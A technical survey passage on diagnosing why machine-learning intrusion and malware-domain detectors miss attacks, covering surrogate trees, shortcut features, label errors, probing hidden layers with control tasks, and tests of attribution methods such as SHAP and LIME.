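| Source of the windows | Alerts by the neural network | Reproduced by the pruned tree | Reproduced by the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
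| Denial of service | 238 | 238 | 233 |
| Replayed messages | 452 | 434 | 434 |
| Random messages (fuzzing) | 192 | 34 | 39 |
| Abuse of the diagnostic protocol | 141 | 0 | 140 |
| Interception between network and gateway | 46 | 1 | 3 |
| Other attacks | 19 | 13 | 13 |
| Recordings without attacks | 8 | 0 | 5 |

Fu's figures also allow an estimate of the pruned tree's fidelity on false alarms. About 90 of the 1,096 alerts were false alarms, including some on benign windows in the attack recordings. The pruned tree reproduced about 20 of the 90, or roughly 22%.

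The pruned tree's fidelity on missed attacks was about 98%, but it labelled 93% of all windows benign, and a tree that labelled every window benign would reproduce every miss. To explain why a detector misses some attacks, a surrogate also has to reproduce the detector's alerts on similar attacks. For interception, the pruned tree reproduced only one of 46 alerts. An analyst should therefore measure fidelity separately on missed attacks, detected attacks, false alarms and correct benign verdicts, and within each kind of attack if there are enough examples.

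Pruning had also removed a probable shortcut. The full tree classified a window without a very short gap as an attack if it contained any message from can9, one of the car's ten internal network connections. Of the 147 test windows that matched this rule, 140 were attacks through the diagnostic protocol, and the other seven came from recordings without attacks. TRUSTEE ranks branches by the number of inputs they classify, so it tends to discard rules for rare attacks. For error analysis, keeping the branches with the most errors would make more sense, even if they cover few inputs.

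Fu checked this rule with Kumar and Thing's earlier comparison, which applies SHAP only to the inputs that follow one branch of the tree. For the 147 windows, the can9 feature had the largest average contribution of all 82 features. It ranked 58th and 73rd for the windows on the pruned tree's two branches. Fu concluded that the neural network uses the rule. The agreement between the two methods supports this conclusion but does not establish how much the network depends on can9. A stronger test would be to send the same diagnostic attacks over another connection and harmless diagnostic messages over can9. If the attacks then went undetected, the 99.5% detection rate that Fu reports for them would be weak evidence that the network can detect them in other cars.

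### What it costs to remove a shortcut

In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) measured how well classifiers of machine-generated domain names score without their shortcuts. Some malware finds its operator by looking up thousands of pseudo-random names, of which the operator registers only one. A classifier can detect the infection from the failed lookups. The best neural network was 99.9% accurate, with a detection rate of 99.98% and a false-alarm rate of 0.26%.

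Drichel and Meyer calculated how much each character contributed to the network's verdicts, clustered the results and inspected the clusters by hand. They then tested the patterns they found by altering names or retraining the network. They identified five biases:

- Length. The longest malicious name in the training data had 59 characters, while benign names could be much longer, so the classifier tended to accept long names.
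- Number of dots. Benign names had about seven dots on average and malicious names about one. When the researchers lengthened the names from one malware family, the share classified as benign jumped at each length that required another dot.
- The prefix "www.". Only 3,382 benign training names and 183 malicious ones had it, out of about 1.2 million in total. Yet when the researchers added it to 585,907 malicious names that the network had detected, the network missed 74% of them.
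- The ending, such as ".com". After the researchers removed the Mirai family from training, the network accepted all Mirai names ending in ".support", which it had never seen, and detected all those ending in ".online".
- Validity and origin. Some 7.6% of the benign names could not exist on the internet, whereas all the malicious ones could. Many benign names also contained the domain of the university where the researchers had recorded them.

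The "www." result shows that a rare pattern can create a large blind spot. An attacker needs to add only four characters to evade a detector that appears almost perfect in testing.

The ending and the number of dots carry information, because some malware families tend to use certain endings. But Drichel and Meyer object to relying on them because the attacker can change them freely. They therefore trained new classifiers on less and less of each name, using only valid names and one example per registered domain. For "www.example.com", the most restricted classifier would receive only "example".

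| Parts of the name available | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, whole name | 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.3% |
| Valid and varied names, whole name | 96.9% | 98.1% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ending | 95.4% | 97.9% | 7.1% |
| The same, without subdomains | 93.1% | 93.7% | 7.6% |
| Registered name only | 89.1% | 88.8% | 10.5% |

Only part of the fall from 99.9% to 89.1% is a loss of useful ability. The first three percentage points were lost when the researchers changed only the selection of names, which removed easy cases from both the test and training data. The original score had partly measured how well the network recognised impossible names and the university's own domain. Removing the ending and the subdomains also removed real evidence, and the most restricted classifier missed two malware families completely.

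The corrected approach held up fairly well on another network. Drichel and Meyer trained a classifier on university traffic from 2017 and tested it on about 311 million benign names a company recorded in April 2019, along with malicious names from the same month. It detected 85.7% of the malicious names on average across 46 malware families, with a false-alarm rate of 0.51%. That rate is much lower than the 10.5% in the table, probably in part because the company's data could contain the same benign domain many times. It still amounts to about 1.6 million false alarms in a month. Drichel and Meyer advise against acting on a single name, since infected machines usually look up many.

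They also propose running the original and restricted classifiers side by side. If only the restricted one flags a name, an attacker may be exploiting a shortcut. If only the original flags it, the name may belong to a family recognisable only by its ending or subdomains. Running both keeps the useful evidence in the full name and reveals some evasion attempts.

### Faults in the data and wrong labels

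Shortcuts usually come from the data. Drichel and Meyer list three relevant pitfalls from earlier security research: samples that do not represent real traffic, inaccurate labels, and artefacts that separate the classes but are unrelated to the task. An analyst can look for some of these before training a model. Comparing the benign and malicious names would have revealed the difference in dots, and the description of the machines behind CIC-IDS2017 explains the difference in time-to-live values. The analyst should also compare the processed data with the original captures, because the single-packet port scans looked different there.

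However, data checks flag many suspect features, and a classifier may not use all of them. A surrogate or an attribution can narrow the list, and altering a suspect feature shows whether the classifier's output depends on it. The analyst has to alter related features together, because the classifier may switch from one to another, as the VPN example shows.

Wrong labels cause a different problem, because they can make correct predictions count as errors. Suppose again that a detector appears to miss 200 of 10,000 attack flows. The dataset's creators labelled all traffic from the attacker's machine as malicious, but the machine also downloaded software updates during the attack. If 150 of the 200 flows are updates, the detector was right about them and missed only 50 of 9,850 attack flows, or 0.5% instead of 2%.

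The software updates would look like a blind spot, even on fresh data labelled by the same rule. Attributions would correctly show which features made them look benign, and a surrogate could reproduce the detector's verdicts perfectly. Someone has to inspect the packets to discover that the detector needs no repair. Retraining it on these labels would teach it to flag software updates.

An attack can also be mislabeled as benign, so that a correct alert counts as a false alarm. In the campus test of nPrintML, Jacobs and colleagues took their labels from Suricata and treated flows without a Suricata alert as benign. The detector classified about 260 of these 1,337 flows as something other than benign. Some of them may have been attacks that Suricata missed, so the true number of false alarms could be lower. Label errors are much less likely to explain the denial-of-service result, because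 Suricata would have had to be wrong about all 1,344 flows.

Drichel and Meyer came across a label error while comparing two classifiers that identify the malware family behind a domain. One classifier often confused the families Ud4 and Dmsniff. The researchers compared the domain names and found that the two families generated identical ones. The maintainers of the malware database confirmed that they were probably the same family and planned to drop the Ud4 label. The second classifier had a higher F1 on Ud4 only because it had guessed better between the two labels.

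## Probing the hidden representations behind an error

Attributions and surrogates relate a detector's input to its output without following the steps in between. If the detector is a neural network, the analyst can also record what each layer computes from a missed attack. A probe, a small classifier trained on these recordings, tests whether they still contain the evidence of the attack. Probes help to distinguish three of the five places where a fault can arise: features that don't contain the evidence, hidden layers that lose it, and an output layer that doesn't use it.

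### Fitting a linear probe

The detector missed 120 slow password-guessing flows. The analyst wants to know whether its hidden layers distinguish them from similar benign flows, such as those from people logging in slowly to the same server. Fitting a linear probe to test this takes four steps.

1. Freeze the detector. Its weights stay fixed, so fitting the probe cannot change the representation under examination.
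2. Run the missed attacks and an equal number of lookalikes through the detector, and record the vector h that one layer computes for each flow.
3. Fit a logistic regression to these vectors. It computes p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), the estimated probability that the flow is an attack. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b.
4. Test the probe on flows from sessions that were not used to fit it.

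The analyst repeats this for each layer and for the input features. A convenient score is the share of attack–lookalike pairs in which the probe gives the attack the higher probability. A probe that guesses scores 50%. The table shows three patterns the analyst might find, with invented scores.

| What the probe receives | Output ignores the evidence | Layers lose the evidence | Features lack the evidence |
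|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | 94% | 94% | 54% |
| First hidden layer | 95% | 81% | 52% |
| Last hidden layer | 93% | 55% | 53% |

If the probe still scores 93% on the last hidden layer, the evidence is still present there. In most detectors, the output layer is a logistic regression on that layer's vectors, so the probe has found other weights that separate the flows. Retraining only the output layer might then be enough. The analyst should first compute the same score from the detector's own output. If the detector also ranks 93% of the pairs correctly, the problem is the threshold rather than the output layer.

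If a logistic regression probe's score falls from 94% on the inputs to 55% on the last layer, the layers have either lost the evidence or encoded it in a form that the probe cannot recover. A small neural network probe can help distinguish these cases.

A probe can also score low on input features that contain the relevant information. Suppose that failed logins indicate an attack only when the pauses between them are regular. A logistic regression on the input features could miss this combination, while a hidden layer might compute it and make it easy for the same kind of probe to recover. The layer would not have added any information, since it computes only from the input. The analyst should therefore also try a nonlinear probe on the input features before concluding that they lack the information.

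The choice of lookalikes matters too. If the benign logins went to a different server, the probe could score well by recognising the server.

### The danger of 120 examples

Suppose the layer's vector has 256 numbers. The 120 attacks and 120 lookalikes are 240 points in a 256-dimensional space, and unless the points line up in an unusual way, a logistic regression can separate them perfectly whatever their labels. With 128 numbers, it could still separate about 88% of all possible random labellings. A perfect score on the flows used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes the difference between attacks and lookalikes.

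Testing on held-out flows solves this problem but leaves few flows for the test. If the analyst holds out 24 of the missed attacks and the probe recognises 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 91%. This interval assumes that the flows are independent. If the 120 flows come from three sessions, the analyst can fit the probe on two and test it on the third, but the flows in that third session are closer to one independent observation than to 40.

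The best remedy is to run the attack program again, against several servers and with varied settings. The analyst can also penalise large weights, or compress the vectors to a few dimensions before fitting. Adding the 280 slow password-guessing flows that the detector caught gives the probe more examples. It also makes the comparison with the detector's output fairer, because the analyst selected the 120 misses for their low scores. The analyst should still report the result for the missed flows separately, since a probe could do well only on the caught ones.

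### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can score well because the layer makes the evidence easy to recover, or because the probe has memorised something else about the examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this memorisation. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to identify each word's part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was assigned a random part of speech that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these assignments only by memorising them. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

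| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The two larger probes perform equally well on the real task, but the neural network with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The most popular way to restrain the probe was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training, but this did not reliably help. Using fewer hidden units did help, as did using fewer training examples on this task.

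The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify. An analyst should likewise be cautious about interpreting a drop of a point or two in probe accuracy between layers of a detector.

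For network traffic, the closest equivalent of a word is often a session. The analyst could give each session a random label, train a control probe on some flows from each session and test it on the rest. If the probe scores 90%, the vectors identify sessions so well that almost any probe would look successful when the flows are split at random. The control probe can do no better than chance on unseen sessions, which is why the fourth step above requires them.

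Servers need a different control, because the same server can appear in both the training and test sessions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a design that would also work here. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed, and these transplants succeed more often with states from early positions. One control gives all states from the same position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat this shuffled control by 28 percentage points on average for one model and 26 for the other, on the same pairwise score as above. For the password-guessing flows, the analyst would shuffle the "attack" and "benign" labels among flows to the same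 server. Shuffling within a session would change nothing, because all its flows have the same label.

Control tasks are a disputed measure of a probe's quality. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labelling may be a trivial task unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that selectivity ranked its new kind of probe wrongly. The probe reached 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real one. This would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the measure's assumption that a representation contains nothing that helps with random labels. Low selectivity is best treated as a warning to investigate.

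Another common check is to fit the same probe to an untrained network with the same structure but random weights. Random layers often preserve much of their input, so a probe can succeed on them too. If the probe scores 93% on the detector and 92% on its untrained copy, training did little to make the evidence easier to extract. However, the detector's last hidden layer still contains the evidence, and its output layer still fails to use it. The comparison therefore helps show what the detector has learned, but is less useful for locating the fault.

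### Whether the detector uses the evidence

Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, warns that a model may not use the information that a probe recovers from it. For example, suppose a detector's last hidden layer outputs two numbers, (2, 1) for a missed attack and (0.8, −0.6) for a benign lookalike. A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives 2 for the attack and 0 for the lookalike, so it separates them. The detector's output layer has weights (0.8, −0.6) and a constant of −3, and it gives −2 for both flows, which corresponds to an attack score of 0.12. The scores are the same because the two flows differ only in a direction that has no effect on the output.

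Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene in it. Probing is a method of the first kind, so to find out whether the detector uses the information a probe has found, the analyst has to change the activations and rerun the rest of the network.

One intervention removes the probe's direction from the vector:

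h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

In the example, removing the direction changes the attack's vector from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), the same as the lookalike's, but the attack's score is still 0.12. If removing the direction had lowered the scores of attacks the detector normally catches, the detector would have been relying on it.

Several directions may contain the same evidence, so the analyst should fit a new probe after each removal and repeat until no probe succeeds. Each removal can also damage unrelated information. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much of the change in score comes from this damage.

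Activation patching replaces activations with those from another input instead of removing them. Suppose the detector gives a fast password-guessing session a score of 0.80 and a slow one 0.20. The analyst runs the slow session again, but with 20 neurons in one layer set to the values they had for the fast session. If the score rises to 0.70, those neurons account for most of the difference in score. Replacing the whole layer would be uninformative in a simple feedforward network, because every later layer would then compute exactly what it computed for the fast session. Naseem calls patching the gold standard for causal attribution, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and that the number of possible combinations grows very rapidly.

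When a classifier misses an attack, the most practical way to test whether its hidden layers held usable evidence may be to try to repair it. The analyst freezes the hidden layers, retrains the output layer on examples that include slow password guessing, and sets the threshold to give the same false-alarm rate as before. If the new output layer catches most slow attacks in sessions it wasn't trained on, the hidden layers held usable evidence.

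### What pretrained traffic networks contain

Beltiukov and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of hidden representations of network traffic, examining four pretrained networks without fine-tuning them. ET-BERT uses only the payloads of a flow's first five packets. YaTC and NetMamba arrange the headers and payloads of the first five packets like an image. The study's version of netFound uses headers, payloads, timings and flow totals from up to 60 packets.

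The researchers ran them on five datasets. Three come from controlled settings: CIC-IDS2017, a collection of traffic from 215 Android apps, and CIC-APT-IIoT24, which contains 25 techniques used in long-running targeted attacks. The other two are samples of real traffic, one from an internet backbone link in California and one from an exchange point in Tokyo.

They first measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of random pairs of flows. Cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.86 across the networks and datasets, ranging from 0.69 for netFound on two datasets to 0.99 for NetMamba on the real traffic. Most flows therefore had vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction. In YaTC, one of the 192 numbers in each vector contributed about a quarter of the similarity.

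A network's vectors can have a high average similarity and still preserve the differences between flows. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but a linear probe can separate them by the second number. The large shared component may still make training harder. Beltiukov and colleagues applied a transformation that removes correlations between the numbers in NetMamba's vectors, then retrained a linear classifier on the transformed vectors. Its F1 rose by 0.35 on the Android apps, by 0.11 on CIC-IDS2017 and by 0.03 on the targeted attacks. The gain on CIC-IDS2017 varied by ±0.27 over five training runs, so it is weak evidence of an improvement in intrusion detection. For the other three networks, none of the transformations they tried raised F1 by more than 0.08 on any dataset.

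Another transformation, whitening, raised NetMamba's F1 on the apps by 0.23. Whitening is linear and normally reversible, so a linear classifier could in principle have done equally well on the original vectors. Training had apparently not reached the right weights after 30 passes through the data. An analyst whose probe fails should rescale the activations and train for longer before concluding that a layer has lost the evidence.

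Beltiukov and colleagues next compared the vectors with the flow features that CICFlowMeter calculates. They used centred kernel alignment, which is close to 1 when flows that are similar by one description are also similar by the other. The average over all features and datasets was 0.143 for netFound, 0.093 for YaTC, 0.066 for NetMamba and 0.029 for ET-BERT. Packet and segment sizes aligned best. Alignment was lower on the real traffic (0.032 and 0.055) than on CIC-IDS2017 (0.091). Low alignment means that a feature has little influence on the overall arrangement of the vectors, but a probe might still recover it from a direction in which the vectors vary only slightly.

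In the third test, the researchers replaced parts of the backbone traffic with other valid values and measured how much the vectors changed. Changing the sequence and acknowledgement numbers affected 5% of YaTC's input but reduced the similarity between the old and new vectors to 0.61, well below the 0.87 between two random flows. Changing the payload reduced the similarity to 0.18 for YaTC, 0.48 for ET-BERT and 0.62 for NetMamba. The researchers consider this dependence on payloads worrying, because payloads are often encrypted or missing in practice. But the payload made up at least 75% of these three networks' inputs, so a large effect is to be expected.

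Small movements in the vectors are harder to interpret. Changing the time-to-live field left netFound's vectors with a similarity of 0.98 to the originals, yet that field was a powerful shortcut for nPrintML. A network fine-tuned on data with the same shortcut could learn to amplify this small difference.

Finally, they probed the frozen vectors with logistic regressions. A network emulator produced a baseline dataset and four variations, each with about 100 flows. The variations changed how senders slow down during congestion, how a router manages its queue, the competing traffic, or all three. The table shows the probe's F1 score for separating each variation from the baseline.

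| What changed | YaTC | ET-BERT | netFound | NetMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion control | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Queue management | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Competing traffic | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| All three | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

Random guessing between two groups of equal size would give an F1 of about 0.5, and half of the 16 scores are below that. netFound did best, but it also receives more of each flow. Congestion shows mainly in the timing of packets during a connection, and a network that receives only the payloads of five packets gets almost no timing information. ET-BERT's low scores may therefore be due to its input rather than its layers. Fitting the same probes to the inputs would help settle this.

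The scores are also uncertain because each probe had only about 200 flows, while netFound's vectors have 1,024 numbers. The main results include neither control tasks nor untrained networks, so they do not show how much of netFound's advantage comes from pretraining. They also do not concern attacks, although slow password guessing is similar in that its evidence also lies in timing.

One supplementary result, the silhouette score, does use attack labels. It measures whether flows with the same label lie closer to each other than to other flows, on a scale from −1 to 1. On CIC-IDS2017, the four networks scored between −0.02 and 0.10. Without fine-tuning, the networks do not group flows by type of attack, though a probe might still find a direction that separates the types.

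### Frozen networks and leaked test data

A classifier trained on top of a frozen network is a kind of probe, and researchers have used such classifiers to test what pretraining teaches a network about encrypted traffic. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) compared five published networks with their own, Pcap-Encoder, on six tasks. Three tasks were to identify the application or website that produced a packet, and the others were to recognise VPN traffic, the type of service and malware. Earlier papers had reported accuracies of up to 98% on encrypted traffic.

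Zhao and colleagues traced much of this success to how the data were split. When researchers assign packets to the training and test sets at random, packets from one flow end up in both. Each flow has its own range of sequence and acknowledgement numbers, and often of timestamps, so a classifier can use these to match a test packet to a flow from training and copy its label. In normal use, the classifier has no labelled packets from the same flow. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept all packets from a flow in the same set, then trained classifiers both with the networks frozen and with all weights trainable.

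| Network | Malware or benign, frozen | 120 websites, frozen | 120 websites, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 100.0% | 10.9% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 99.5% | 15.5% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 97.6% | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 100.0% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 99.4% | 1.9% | 39.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 100.0% | 71.0% | 77.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the published networks provide poor representations for traffic classification. Pcap-Encoder did better because the researchers had trained it to answer questions about packet headers, such as the value of the time-to-live field. But simple classifiers without pretraining did as well or better. The test was somewhat unfair to networks designed for whole flows. For example, the researchers repeated a single packet 72 times to fill netFound's input.

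The collapse did not extend to recognising malware, where all six frozen networks were at least 97.6% accurate. Their vectors therefore clearly contained something that separated malicious from benign packets. It is less certain that this was evidence of malicious behaviour, because the malware ran in a controlled environment and the recordings may contain shortcuts.

When a fine-tuned detector makes an error, an analyst should probe that detector rather than the pretrained network it started from. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples can overwrite much of what a network learned before, so results for the pretrained network may no longer apply.

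Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, confirmed much of this but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They classified whole flows from the same 120 websites, kept flows separate and hid addresses and ports. Leaving these identifiers in raised the macro F1 of the fine-tuned ET-BERT from 60% to 85%. With the identifiers hidden and the network frozen, ET-BERT scored only 11%.

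Liu and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to the way ET-BERT learns. It divides the bytes a, b, c, d into the overlapping pairs ab, bc and cd. During pretraining, it has to predict a hidden pair such as bc, but b and c are still visible in the neighbouring pairs, so it can succeed by copying them. Liu and colleagues built ByteBERT, which has the same internal structure and training schedule but treats each byte separately. With the network frozen, its macro F1 was 49%. The traffic therefore contained evidence that the original pretraining had not taught the network to represent.

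Liu and colleagues also found where in the flow this evidence lies. Their best network was 90.4% accurate on the original data. Shuffling the payload of the first recorded packet, which contains unencrypted parts of the connection's setup, reduced the accuracy to 61.1%. Shuffling the payloads of the other four packets reduced it only to 89.0%. Probing needs to be complemented by this kind of intervention, which shows which part of the input the classifier depends on.

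*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) shows that a network can represent traffic well and still misclassify it. A network trained on one collection of traffic scored a macro F1 of 0.25 or 0.29 on another, no better than a trivial classifier. In one direction of transfer, five labelled flows per class raised the score to 0.68 with the network still frozen. Its hidden vectors must already have separated the new flows reasonably well, but the original rule for classifying them no longer fitted. If a company moves a detector to a new computer network and it begins to miss attacks, the company may therefore be able to use a few labelled flows to find out whether the hidden layers or only the output layer needs retraining.

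### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A concept vector is a direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to a property people can name, such as long pauses between attempts. The analyst collects flows with and without the property, fits a linear classifier to their activations and uses its weights as the direction v. The dot product of v and the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the activations, ∇f(h)·v, shows whether the score would rise or fall if the property became slightly stronger. In the two-number example above, the result for the probe's direction is zero because the output layer does not use it.

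Developers can also build named properties into a network. *Traffic-CBM* (2026) classifies encrypted traffic through 18 concepts: six are statistical, four are temporal, and the rest are derived from bytes and from relations between packets. With such a network, an analyst could see whether an error came from a wrong concept or from how the final stage combined the concepts. Developers can't build concepts into a detector already in service, so its concept vectors have to come from labelled examples.

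Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They turn a layer's vector into a much longer one in which only a few numbers are above zero, and learn to reconstruct the original from it. Ideally, each number in the longer vector stands for one recognisable pattern, which could help an analyst who does not know in advance what to look for in a group of missed attacks.

In *From Packets to Patterns*, Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to encrypted phone traffic, though not to detect attacks. They recorded university students' traffic for seven weeks and had enough data to analyse 25 students. A neural network learned each student's usual behaviour from hourly summaries, and the autoencoder divided the network's representation into patterns such as activity at certain times of day. Some of these patterns followed weekly changes in loneliness and sleep problems that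 predefined traffic features did not capture. The method may therefore be able to extract meaningful patterns from traffic, but the associations are tentative because they come from only 25 students on one course.

A readable pattern in a network may not be something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders to find patterns in language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in copies with random weights. Another language model described each pattern, and an automated test scored how well the description predicted where the pattern appeared. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. The random models' patterns tended to respond to one or a few words, whereas the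 trained models' patterns became more abstract in later layers.

Traffic has regularities of its own, such as fixed header fields, so a neural network with random weights could produce neat patterns on traffic too. An analyst who finds a pattern shared by many missed attacks should check that it is absent from an untrained copy of the detector and that changing it changes the detector's score.

### Missed intrusions and tree ensembles

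No published study appears to have fitted probes to the attacks that an intrusion detector missed. The evidence that this would work is indirect, coming from language models, where researchers developed the controls for probing, and from neural networks that analyze traffic, mostly to classify applications or network conditions.

Marino and colleagues explained errors by changing the input and concluded that misclassified records often had conflicting characteristics. Probes could extend this finding by showing whether the last hidden layer still represents the signs of an attack in such records, or only those of normal traffic.

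Zaro's neural networks would be a good place to start because the cause of their blind spot is known. He withheld password guessing from training, and they then caught almost none of it. If a probe on the last hidden layer could separate these attacks from benign logins in unseen sessions, a new output layer and a modest number of labelled attacks might be enough to fix the blind spot. If the probe failed on that layer but succeeded on the flow features, the hidden layers would need retraining too.

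This kind of probing is not possible with a tree ensemble. Each test in a tree uses an original feature, and its result only determines which test comes next, so no stage computes a new vector in which evidence could be kept or lost. The analyst can record the final branch that a flow reaches in each tree, but this shows only where the flow ended up and gives no intermediate representations to compare.

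Fitting a new classifier to the input features is still worthwhile. If it separates the missed attacks from benign lookalikes in new sessions, the features contain the necessary information but the ensemble does not use it. Training the ensemble on more examples of the attack, or with different settings, may then help. If several kinds of classifier fail, the detector probably needs other features, such as the time between connections.

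## Measuring whether an attribution can be trusted

An attribution method returns a number for every feature, whether or not those numbers reflect what the detector did. If SHAP attributes a missed attack mainly to the connection rate and LIME attributes it mainly to the packet size, the analyst has no correct attribution to check them against. Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare an attribution with the detector's behaviour, for example by changing the top-ranked features and measuring how much the detector's score changes. Many of these tests are flawed when applied to flow data, because they give the detector flows that no network could produce.

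### Six criteria from malware detection

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, proposed six criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy measures how quickly the score of the model's chosen class falls when the analyst removes the features that the explanation ranks highest. After k removals, it is DA_k(x) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, x_k = 0)_c, where c is the chosen class. A steeper fall is better.
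- Sparsity measures how few features get a large contribution, because an analyst can check only a few. It scales the contributions to the range −1 to 1 and takes the share within a distance r of zero, MAZ(r) = ∫ h(x) dx from −r to r, where h is their normalised histogram.
- Completeness means that the method produces a usable explanation for every possible input.
- Stability is the overlap |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k between the k top features from two runs on the same input. It should be close to 1.
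- Efficiency means that the explanation arrives quickly enough not to delay the analyst's work.
- Robustness means that an attacker cannot separate the explanation from the verdict by slightly altering the input.

They tested six methods on four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that finds vulnerabilities in source code. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use the network's weights. LRP passes the score backwards through the network and keeps its total the same at every layer. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only query the network. LEMNA resembles LIME but fits a mixture of several linear models. The table shows averages over the four networks. For descriptive accuracy, it gives the area under the curve, so lower is better.

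| Method | Descriptive accuracy (area) | Sparsity | Stability | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.00 | 0.04 s |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.00 | 0.07 s |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.32 | 0.21 s |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.00 | 0.01 s |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.31 | 175 s |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.31 | 15 s |

Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP when the analyst has access to the model's weights, and LIME otherwise. They judged robustness from published attacks, which existed for every method except LEMNA.

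This ranking does not transfer directly to intrusion detection. All four models were neural networks, and the SHAP results came from Kernel SHAP, which relies on sampling. The exact version of SHAP for tree ensembles does not have this instability. LIME and LEMNA used 500 variations per input, although some inputs had thousands of features. More variations would probably have made both methods more stable but slower.

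The completeness result matters more for missed intrusions. Removing a few features often made a malicious app look benign, but random changes rarely made a benign app look malicious. In one of the Android datasets, only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their variations classified as malicious. For many of the others, the regression behind SHAP or LIME had no differences in verdict to fit, so the explanation could be all zeros. The same can happen with a missed attack, because the classifier has labeled it benign. Fitting the regression to the model's score instead of its verdict should help, since the score can change without crossing the threshold.

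Descriptive accuracy also depends on the value that replaces a removed feature. The password-guessing detector from the earlier example gave a missed attack an attack score of 0.20 and therefore a benign score of 0.80. If the analyst replaces the connection rate with that of the detected session, the benign score falls to 0.35, while replacing the failed logins lowers it only to 0.70. An explanation that ranks the connection rate first therefore does well. If the replacement values come from benign traffic instead, changing the connection rate lowers the benign score only to 0.70, so the same explanation does much worse. Zero is a sensible replacement for a feature that records whether an app requests a permission, but much less sensible for a flow's duration or average packet size.

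### Tests on intrusion detectors

Later evaluations, including those by Tritscher, Arreche and their colleagues, covered intrusion detectors. Lukas and Garcia, in *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security* (2024), used real encrypted traffic from ten computers over five days. Their dataset had 36,168 samples of normal and background traffic and 1,729 of malicious traffic, each with 38 features. They replaced features in the order of importance given by an explanation and counted the steps until the classification changed. As a control, they also replaced features in random order.

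They tested LIME, SHAP, Anchors, which finds if-then rules that are sufficient for a verdict, and RISE, which estimates importance from randomly sampled versions of the input. The table shows the average number of steps for three of their four detectors, with feature values replaced by either the feature's median or −1 (a value that never occurs in the data).

| Detector and replacement | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | RISE | Random order |
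|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, −1 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Gradient-boosted trees, −1 | 24.2 | 35.0 | 35.7 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| Neural network, −1 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 16.7 |
| Random forest, median | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees, median | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Neural network, median | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

When features were replaced with −1, SHAP and Anchors did worse than random order on the gradient-boosted trees. When features were replaced with medians, every method beat random order, but random order needed only about one and a half steps on the tree ensembles, so a good explanation could do little better. About 95% of the samples were not malicious, so the medians are close to normal values, and replacing a missed attack's features with them is unlikely to reveal why the detector missed it.

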